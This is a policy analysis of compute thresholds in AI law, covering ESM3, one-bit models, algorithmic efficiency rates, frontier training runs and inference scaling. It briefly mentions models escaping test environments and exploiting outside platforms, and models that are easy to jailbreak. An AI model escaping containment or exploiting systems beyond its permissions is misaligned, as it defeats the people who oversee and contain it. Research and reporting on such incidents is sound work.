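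The network has two layers, which it uses repeatedly. It starts with the puzzle, a draft answer and a set of internal notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and then repeats the cycle. Training rewards it for getting closer to the correct grid over up to 16 rounds of revision. This repetition gives a small network some of the power of a much deeper one.

The 6ND formula is also unreliable for recursive models, because it assumes that a model uses each weight once per token. A recursive model uses its weights many times, so the real count can be roughly ten times higher. Training for ARC took about three days on four H100 chips. At the speed per chip that Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, that comes to around 4 × 10^20 FLOP, still only 1/25,000 of the European threshold.

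The training data explain much of the result. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the network on the public training puzzles and the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the test answers. She made about a thousand variants of each puzzle, for example by changing its colours or rotating the grid. The network also learns a separate label for every puzzle, so it must train on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt the answer. It cannot read or write text, and solving Sudoku or mazes required separately trained networks.

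A language model that does well on ARC usually does well on many other tests too, because the same general training produced all of its abilities. For a tiny network trained only on ARC, a high score does not predict performance on other tests. These networks show that one impressive ability can require very little compute, but they are not evidence that a broadly capable model could be trained with equally little.

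### ESM3 and dangerous specialists

Narrow abilities can still be dangerous. ESM3 is a family of models that work with proteins instead of human language. They represent a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function as tokens. A user can supply some of these, such as a desired function and a fragment of the sequence, and the model fills in the rest. The largest version has 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, which has 1.4 billion, while users reach the larger ones through an online service with safety filters.

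Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the EU should require providers of such models to assess and reduce the risk of misuse. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that they did not test them in experiments. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

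ESM3's reported training compute is 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic-risk models. Lowering the threshold would not be enough to cover ESM3, because only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model, and ESM3 produces none of the text, speech, images or video that count as signs of generality under the European Commission's guidelines. Yet the Act's Annex XIII criteria for designating systemic-risk models mention biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs.

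Qureshi and colleagues therefore want the Commission to interpret "generality" broadly enough to include a wide range of tasks within biology. The Commission could then designate ESM3 despite its low compute. They also want the Commission to revise the guidelines, which it can do by itself. Amending the Act to let the Commission designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose would be slower but more robust. Export controls on biological models could also help, though not against misuse inside the EU.

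The paper appears to assign the compute figure to the wrong version of ESM3. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest model, but the 6ND formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. The figure fits the 98-billion-parameter model much better, if that model was trained on the data a little more than twice over.

This weakens their claim that even the smallest version exceeds the 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models, but it strengthens their broader argument. The version that anyone can download, and that a malicious user could run without safety filters, probably took less than a hundredth of the training compute of the largest. Qureshi and colleagues say all three versions have the same core functions, but expect the larger ones to do better on harder tasks. The revoked US order set a separate limit for biology models, also 10^23,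 which would have covered the largest version but probably not the open one.

### One-bit models and cheaper arithmetic

Operation counts are comparable between models only if each operation contributes about equally to capability. This is a reasonable assumption for the number formats in common use. Erben and colleagues report that halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed, but that a 32-bit model is only marginally better than a 16-bit one trained with the same number of operations. Lower precision therefore saves time and money with little loss of capability per operation.

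One-bit models take this much further. In *BitNet* (2023), Wang, Ma and colleagues built transformers in which most weights are either +1 or −1 when the model runs. Multiplying a number by +1 or −1 either leaves it unchanged or flips its sign, so the computer can apply these weights using only addition and subtraction. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) describes a later version that also allows weights of zero. With three possible values, each weight carries about 1.58 bits of information.

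For a model with 30 billion parameters processing 512 tokens, Wang and colleagues estimate that matrix multiplication would use 7.66 joules of energy in an ordinary 16-bit transformer and 0.20 joules in BitNet, a ratio of 38.3. Erben and colleagues divided the 6 in the training-compute formula 6ND by this ratio and suggested that the count for large BitNet models might be as low as 0.16ND.

That step is wrong because energy use can fall by more than the number of operations does. In Wang and colleagues' equations, BitNet performs as many additions as an ordinary transformer but avoids nearly all the multiplications. The number of operations in a forward pass therefore falls by about half, from 2N to N per token. Much of the energy saving comes from each remaining addition using less energy. Wang and colleagues put the energy for a 16-bit floating-point addition at 0.16 picojoules, about 23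 times the 0.007 picojoules for an 8-bit integer addition.

Also, the energy ratio describes inference, while 6ND estimates training compute. During training, BitNet keeps a high-precision copy of every weight, because most updates are too small to turn a +1 into a −1 and would otherwise be lost. It also calculates those updates in high precision. Training compute is about 5ND if only the multiplications in the forward pass disappear, and about 4ND if the backward pass also avoids multiplying by one-bit weights.

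Developers may not achieve even that reduction on current chips. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that standard chips and software generally lack efficient support for BitNet's mixture of number formats. If a developer trains such a model with ordinary matrix multiplication, the chips still perform the full 6ND operations.

The reported total depends heavily on the formula used. Ma and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula and 1.3 × 10^21 by the reduced one. At a larger scale, a developer could train a model with 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP by the usual formula and report only 10^25 by the reduced one.

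The usual 6ND formula also seems to predict capability better than the 0.16ND formula. Wang and colleagues trained one-bit and 16-bit models of up to 30 billion parameters on the same data. The one-bit models had somewhat higher loss, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. By 3 billion parameters, a later version whose weights can take three values matched an ordinary model of the same size. So a one-bit model is about as capable as an ordinary one with the same 6ND total, but the 0.16ND formula would make it look 38 times more efficient in training.

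Ma and colleagues also compared their finished model with other small models. The compute totals below use the 6ND formula, and the table omits two models made partly by distillation.

| Model | Parameters | Pre-training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM | 2 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1.3 × 10^22 | 42.1 |
| BitNet b1.58 | 2 billion | 4 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 | 54.2 |
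| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 11 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 55.2 |

BitNet scored well above SmolLM2 with less than half the compute, and Qwen2.5 scored one point higher than BitNet with more than three times the compute. The developers used different data and post-training, so BitNet's one-bit weights may not explain these differences. Differences of this size are also common among ordinary small models.

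Erben and colleagues' general advice to count the operations the computer actually performs is sound, but it does not lead to 0.16ND. Legal wording could still affect which operations count. California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", so it covers BitNet's integer additions. The EU's AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, so a provider could argue that integer additions are excluded. The provider would still have to count the high-precision arithmetic in the backward pass, which makes up a large part of the training compute.

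## How fast better algorithms lower the compute a capability needs

Better architectures, training methods and data reduce the compute that a given capability needs. The faster this happens, the sooner a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Published estimates range from about 1.6 to 60 times less compute each year for the same result. Much of this spread arises because researchers measured different things and studied models of different sizes.

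### Compute-equivalent gain

If an old training method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C/f(C), then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain over the old one. For example, if the old method needs 10^25 FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10^24, the gain is 5.

Most researchers have treated the gain as a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function of compute, C, because it can change with scale. A method with a gain of 5 at 10^18 FLOP might have a gain of 2 or 50 at 10^25. The gain is undefined for some levels of performance because the old method stops improving before it reaches them.

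The rate also depends on the level of performance. Erdil and Besiroglu found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the compute image classifiers needed for 60% accuracy halved about every eight months. For 88% accuracy, which only the best recent models had reached, it halved in about three weeks.

### Inferring the rate from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 test results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a standard scaling law:

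L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a newer model counts as if it were larger and had trained on more text. The best-fitting growth rates imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

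Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and their data do not show even a 10,000-fold gain. Their method covers only pre-training and cannot separate better algorithms from better data.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more serious problem. Developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the methods' effect to the data, and progress looks slower than it is. If good methods let a developer lead with less data, progress looks faster than it is. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias.

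Whitfill has some evidence that the published rate is too fast. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress in using data is a fitted trend divided by β, so the low value could make that estimate about nine times too fast. Applying the same correction to the whole result would lengthen the halving time from eight months to about six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

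### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers of 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of encoding each token's position reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and moving it earlier in each layer reduced compute by a factor of 1.87. Replacing a simple rule for updating the weights with a more adaptive one reduced it by a factor of 1.67. Different schedules for the size of those updates made less than 5% difference.

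Multiplying these gains by the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers gives a factor of 21.7, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of only 7.9. They think this is because the parts of a design suit one another. A Model T engine, for example, would probably perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping single parts exaggerates how much each one contributed.

They then included published estimates for improvements they could not easily test: factors of about 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. That brought the total to 75.8, still only about 1/290 of 22,000.

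Most of the missing gain may come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to about 20 million parameters and transformers with up to about 29 million. Loss above the unavoidable minimum fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training compute. At equal loss, the transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase. The measured advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Undoing the improvements made to transformers since 2017 barely changed how fast their loss fell with compute.

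At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for an extrapolated 352-fold gain in efficiency. A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text contributes a further factor of 3.7. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws had favoured larger models, but a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla showed that more text would work better. The remaining improvements contribute a factor of about 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or roughly a doubling of efficiency every year from 2012 to 2023, which leaves a gap of only 6.5 times.

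Changing the difference between the measured slopes by 25% in either direction puts this total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of the evidence, objects that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but they don't reliably show how large it has become.

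### Why the baseline matters

If a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method researchers use for comparison. Suppose developers train larger mixture-of-experts models every year but invent nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, compared with LSTMs, these models would appear to become 63% more efficient each year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Compared with ordinary transformers, they would remain twice as efficient, with no annual improvement.

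A fixed legal threshold becomes outdated only when new methods improve on today's best. If a capability takes 10^25 FLOP with today's best method, it will still take 10^25 next year unless someone finds a better one, even if transformers' efficiency advantage over LSTMs keeps growing. Past rates of algorithmic progress may therefore overstate how quickly a threshold goes out of date. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly concludes that a hard cap on training compute would hold back capabilities for longer than earlier estimates implied.

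As with transformers, the gain from other improvements can change with compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2 for mixtures of experts, but Forethought cites later work that found gains of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20, both growing with compute. The gain from data filtering can shrink. A paper Forethought cites found that removing low-quality text helps small training runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A gain measured in a small experiment could therefore be larger, smaller or absent at 10^25 FLOP.

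### Newer estimates

Several newer studies measure test scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* subtracts the effect of compute, measured within Llama model families, from progress at the frontier and credits the rest to better methods and data. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. The factor is four or five using the two older Llama families and 20 using Llama 3.1, whose scores rise more slowly with compute, so less of the progress is credited to compute. The full range is 1 to 50.

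Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. They also tracked the least training compute used by any model that could reach a fixed, fairly low score. Over the period their data cover, this minimum fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when they included small developers.

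MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also tracks the models that needed the least compute, fitting a line through the successive records at each capability level. On a weighted average, the compute needed falls 60-fold each year, halving every two months. Epoch AI warns that such lines often depend on a handful of models and can give absurd results, including a 30,000-fold fall in one year.

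The model that needs the least training compute for a capability matters more to a regulator than the average one, because a single efficient developer is enough to bring that capability below the threshold. But some of this efficiency comes from distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its parent model's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the parent. The EU's compute count also leaves out the parent, so distillation can bring a capability below the EU threshold.

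Controlled experiments give much lower rates. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from different years, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gives 44-fold, but the measured joint reduction was about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, so gains from data and design overlap too, at least when measured in compute. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text.

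The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives almost the same rate. Programmers compete to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips, using the same data. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, calculates that the compute required fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between GPT-2 in 2019 and the records of 2026. Some of the winning techniques probably work only at that model size, and the contest excludes gains from better data.

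Progress in post-training is harder to measure because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. Epoch AI's review lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute, but that was one large step and does not give an annual rate. The review's only annual figure for post-training is an informal guess of three times from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Ho, who wrote the review, estimates that progress across all training is about ten times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

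AI systems also do some of the research that finds these gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) roughly estimates that better models would speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research output by at least 15%. Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The paper describes that figure as too high, and even if it were accurate, it would amount to only about 9% per point.

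Self-reported productivity does not show how fast compute requirements are falling. A faster fall would not prove that AI research assistants caused it, because better data or larger training runs could produce the same pattern, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out. Most of the rates above come from models released by 2025, so they would miss any acceleration since then.

### How far a fixed threshold drifts

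If algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, the compute a capability needs halved about every 9 months. If they became 100 times more efficient, slightly more than Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale total, it halved about every 20 months. The table applies these and other rates to a capability that initially takes 10^25 FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time | FLOP needed after two years |
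|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, cheapest models | 60 times | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10 times | 4 months | 1 × 10^23 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 5 months | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 22,000 times over 11 years | 2.5 times | 9 months | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 3,360 times over 11 years | 2.1 times | 11 months | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 times | 18 months | 4.1 × 10^24 |
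| 100 times over 11 years | 1.5 times | 20 months | 4.3 × 10^24 |

These results are illustrative, because the rates come from different scales and measure different things. The last two rows describe models trained with at most a millionth of 10^25 FLOP. The 3,360 is an extrapolation, and the top rows depend on outside estimates of developers' compute. Ho and colleagues calculated their 22,000 over nine years, and using that period instead would lower the result from 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

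Even the slower rates matter over the life of a law. A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the three US states, would need only 10^25, the European threshold, after about two and a half years if compute requirements halved every 9 months, and after about five and a half years if they halved every 20 months. At Epoch AI's rate, it would take one year. A legislature that reviews its threshold every few years could keep up with the slow rates but not the fast ones.

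### What a new architecture would do

These calculations assume steady progress, but the largest known gain came from a single invention, the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimate its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a 95% range of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues, who let the gain vary with scale, put it at about 77 for the amounts of compute in use in 2017. A new architecture with a similar gain would immediately cut the compute needed for a 10^25 FLOP capability to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP by the first estimate, or 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP by the second. Steady progress at the 9-month rate would take about two years to reach the first figure and five to reach the second.

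Whether smaller developers could use the new architecture depends on how its gain grows with scale. If the gain were only 2 at 10^22 FLOP but grew as quickly as the transformer's did over the LSTM, it would reach about 14 at 10^25 and 26 at 10^26. A capability that used to take 10^26 FLOP would then take 3.8 × 10^24, well below both legal thresholds. Renting the chips for that run would cost about $5 million, at the hourly price Heim and Koessler assumed and the speed Meta achieved. Many companies could afford this, but a university would struggle to. So even if a gain favours developers with a lot of compute, models that a fixed threshold was meant to cover can fall below it.

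Small experiments might give little warning of such a jump. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could do worse than existing ones at small scale and overtake them only in large runs. Forethought argues that more compute makes these methods easier to find, because their advantage becomes too large to overlook. The first to find one would then probably be a company that already trains very large models, and it might keep the method secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) raises that possibility for algorithmic improvements in general.

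## Whether the riskiest models will keep coming from the largest training runs

A compute threshold can still work as compute requirements fall if dangerous abilities keep appearing first in the largest training runs. Supporters expect this because developers with the most compute can also use better methods, which keeps them ahead. Evidence up to late 2026 only partly supports this argument. The companies with the largest computing budgets still tend to reach new capabilities first, but not always in their largest training runs.

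### Access and performance effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines how much performance a dollar of training buys. This depends on how many operations the dollar pays for and how much each operation achieves, and both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

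Such improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also increase the performance a given budget can buy, so the leading developers can reach higher levels than before (the performance effect).

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 6 × 10^26 FLOP with current methods, and methods become three times as efficient each year. A developer that can use 2 × 10^26 FLOP per run reaches the ability after one year. A developer with a tenth of that compute needs about three years, and one with a hundredth needs about five. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only the first developer's model. But by the time the second developer reaches the ability, the first has had about two years to study it and can train much stronger models.

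Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant and that everyone has the same methods. Dropping those assumptions mostly favours the leading developers. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mainly at the largest companies, which also keep more of their best methods secret than they used to.

Methods differ greatly between companies, though the best-funded companies are not always the most efficient. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, compared with small developers, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of each operation and Microsoft about 60 times as much. These figures include any gains from help that a company's models received from stronger ones. They also found that compute dominates progress at the frontier, but their data end in March 2025, when GPT-4.5 was the best model in the sample.

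The leaders' advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer helps much with that task. Caputo describes a possible ceiling for language models, the "pretraining frontier", which is the most that developers can achieve by scaling up pre-training alone with the text, chips and energy available. If the leaders were stuck at that frontier, many more companies could catch up by other means, and regulators could no longer watch only a few companies.

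### Diminishing returns

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will shrink even if there is no hard ceiling. They compare a "meek" developer, which spends $1,000 on training each year, with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips, which multiply the operations per dollar by 1.4 a year, and from better algorithms, which multiply the value of each operation by 2.8. They use this scaling law:

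L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

L is the loss, and C is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. As C grows, both developers' losses approach that minimum, so the gap between them shrinks toward zero.

If $1,000 buys 10^20 FLOP at the start, the formula gives a gap that peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. The gap falls to 0.09 by year ten and 0.01 by year twenty. By year ten, the leader is spending about $340 million on training, while the meek developer is still spending only $1,000.

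The meek developer never overtakes the leader in this model, and the number of years it trails by grows. It matches the leader's third-year loss in about the sixth year, but the leader's tenth-year loss only in the nineteenth. The leader would therefore still be first to reach any ability that requires a particular loss. Convergence makes a compute threshold less useful only if the small remaining difference in loss does not matter for dangerous abilities.

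A small difference in accuracy could matter a lot for long tasks. If a leading model gets each step right 99% of the time and a weaker one 95%, the leading model completes a 50-step task about 60% of the time and the weaker one about 8%. Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern when they convert loss into scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The leading model keeps its advantage longer when a task requires more correct answers.

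The assumption that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms also looks doubtful. Gundlach, Fogelson and others later found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, so small developers gain less from it. If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for a small developer and still by 2.8 for the leader, the gap after ten years would be about 0.25 instead of 0.09.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use had been catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro. When they compared models by parameter count, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. They also doubt that their argument applies to reinforcement learning, because a model trained that way can learn skills beyond those needed to predict human text.

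### DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of a small training run producing a model close to the frontier. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, is a mixture of experts. *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives 37 billion active parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens for R1's May 2025 version, which has the same design. The 6ND formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. If post-training used 20% of the total compute, as Erben and colleagues guessed for R1, the total was about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half the European threshold and about 4% of the American one.

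R1 is an example of the access effect. With its release in January 2025, DeepSeek reproduced an ability that OpenAI, which had more compute, had shown four months earlier in its first reasoning models. But a follower's model can be riskier than the leader's if its safeguards are weaker. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack or jailbreak (get to ignore their safety training) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

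GPT-5 is harder to reconcile with the supporters' argument, because it was OpenAI's best model but did not come from its largest training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that GPT-4.5's pre-training used 100 to 200 times as much compute as R1's, or roughly 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

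GPT-5 was nevertheless much more capable than GPT-4.5. The slopes in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* imply that an equally large improvement within a family of Llama models would take 16 to 100 times more compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend of earlier GPT models. It also quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

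GPT-5 still came from a company with a very large computing budget, so it fits well with Pilz and colleagues' argument, which is about developers with such budgets. According to media reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, not for final training runs or for serving users. But a legal threshold applies to the compute behind a single model, and the EU's count leaves out experiments that contribute only to the staff's knowledge. A company can therefore use its larger budget to find better methods and take the lead with a fairly small final run.

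### Claude models below 10^26

Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that GPT-5 was not an exception. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish said that most of them were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". He did not name the models or explain how Anthropic counts compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, he later clarified that the totals include post-training and reinforcement learning. This rules out the most obvious reason the totals might be too low, but it is still unclear whether they include generating synthetic data or, for a distilled model, training its parent.

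IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The figures make Anthropic look efficient, which is in its interest. But McCandlish also used them to support a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which he said might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a correction quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. At Meta's speed and Heim and Koessler's chip price, $30 million buys about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but most of the models it released in 2026 were still below 10^26 FLOP.

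McCandlish's statement and David Sacks's figure of about 10^27 for leading models could both be true if "most" Claude models are below 10^26 and the few strongest are far above it. Vladimir Nesov thinks this is likely. He guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26 and that several of its smaller Opus models did not.

The 10^27 figure is also poorly supported. EconoTimes gives no calculation for it. *My picture of the present in AI* gets a similar number for Mythos by calculating how much compute about 200,000 H100 chips could supply in three months, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. That is the compute a company could have used, and it may have used much less. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 models, and after McCandlish's post he considered a figure about four times lower.

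The table compares these estimates with the two legal thresholds. All the estimates come from outside the companies except the limit for Claude models, which comes from McCandlish.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4.2 × 10^24 | Parameters, tokens and a guess at post-training | No | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 2.4 × 10^25 | Assumed cost of $30 million | Probably | No |
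| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10^26 | Anthropic's statement | Not disclosed | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 | Outside estimate, pre-training only | Yes | Probably |
| Claude Mythos | about 10^27 | Estimate from available chips | Yes | Probably |

A single model trained with more than 10^26 operations can make a company a frontier developer under California's SB 53. The National Law Review summarises the term as covering anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Anthropic's revenue is high enough to make it a large frontier developer, with the law's heaviest duties, but only if it has trained or begun to train at least one such model.

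SB 53 does not count a model trained with less than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, even if the law covers the company that developed it. The company can release such a model without publishing a transparency report, even if it is the most capable model in the world. The law's incident reporting also concerns frontier models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone.

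Lawmakers could close this gap by no longer making basic duties depend on compute. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations for state safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. It cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If the legislature applied such standards to every developer, a compute total of 5 × 10^25 operations would no longer exempt a model from them.

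### First appearance and later spread

A threshold may cover the first model with a dangerous ability but miss later models that have it. Suppose the first such model takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is Nesov's working figure for Claude Fable 5. If compute requirements halve every nine months, a developer could match it with less than 10^26 FLOP after about 14 months. If they fall tenfold a year, it would take less than six months. Nesov thinks the methods that became available in 2026 already cut the compute needed to about a third, so a model as capable as Fable 5 would take about 10^26 FLOP.

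One practical measure of this spread is how far models with open weights, which anyone can download, lag behind closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had half a year earlier. Epoch AI also reported that open models that run on a personal computer were less than a year behind the frontier at the end of 2025. Users can remove the safeguards from open models, and the developer cannot withdraw copies already downloaded.

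Open models' lag in overall capability seems fairly stable, because the best open models gain 13.3 points a year by Ivanov's figure, close to the 14 points for the best models of any kind.

Distillation shortens the lag because a follower can train on a stronger model's answers instead of working out how to produce them itself. But the follower needs access to the stronger model before it can start, so distillation spreads an ability faster without normally letting the follower reach it first. A leader can slow this by keeping a model private or limiting access to it. It is unclear how much distillation and better methods each contribute to keeping open models close to closed ones.

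A company can also distil its own models, by training a very large model, keeping it for internal use, and releasing a smaller one that learned from it. The public would then first see a new ability in a model that may be below the threshold, although the ability originated in a model above it. Nesov speculates that Anthropic may have made Claude Opus 4.8 partly in this way, from Mythos. A law that attaches duties only to the release of large models would not address the danger from either the large model's internal use or the smaller model's release. SB 53's reporting rule partly covers internal use.

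An ability can also spread without new training. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer may publish a model's weights, sell access to it, or have the weights stolen. Regulators can use a compute threshold to justify requiring security before a theft, but not to detect that someone has copied the model.

The delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread is useful only if someone uses it to prepare. Gundlach and colleagues call this delay a "governance window", in which a few organisations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that in cybersecurity, organisations with stronger models could use them to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Defenders would have to find the flaws and get the repairs installed within the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured. They may have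 less of a chance in biology, because even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

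## More computation at the time of use

A finished model can become more capable without further training if its user or developer lets it compute for longer on each task. Researchers call this inference scaling. The extra computation counts as inference, so the model's training compute is the same whether it uses a thousand tokens on a problem or a hundred million.

The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so it can break a problem into steps, detect a mistake and start again. An agent can also run code between steps and use the results. Earlier language models gained little from longer reasoning. According to *Position*, a 2026 paper by Goemans, Altman and colleagues from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reinforcement learning taught later models to use the extra tokens well.

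Users can also run a model many times on the same problem. If it succeeds in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Someone still has to pick out the right answer, which is easy when tests can check a program and harder with medical advice. Several agents can also share one job. For example, each can search a different part of a program for security flaws.

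### Ord's argument

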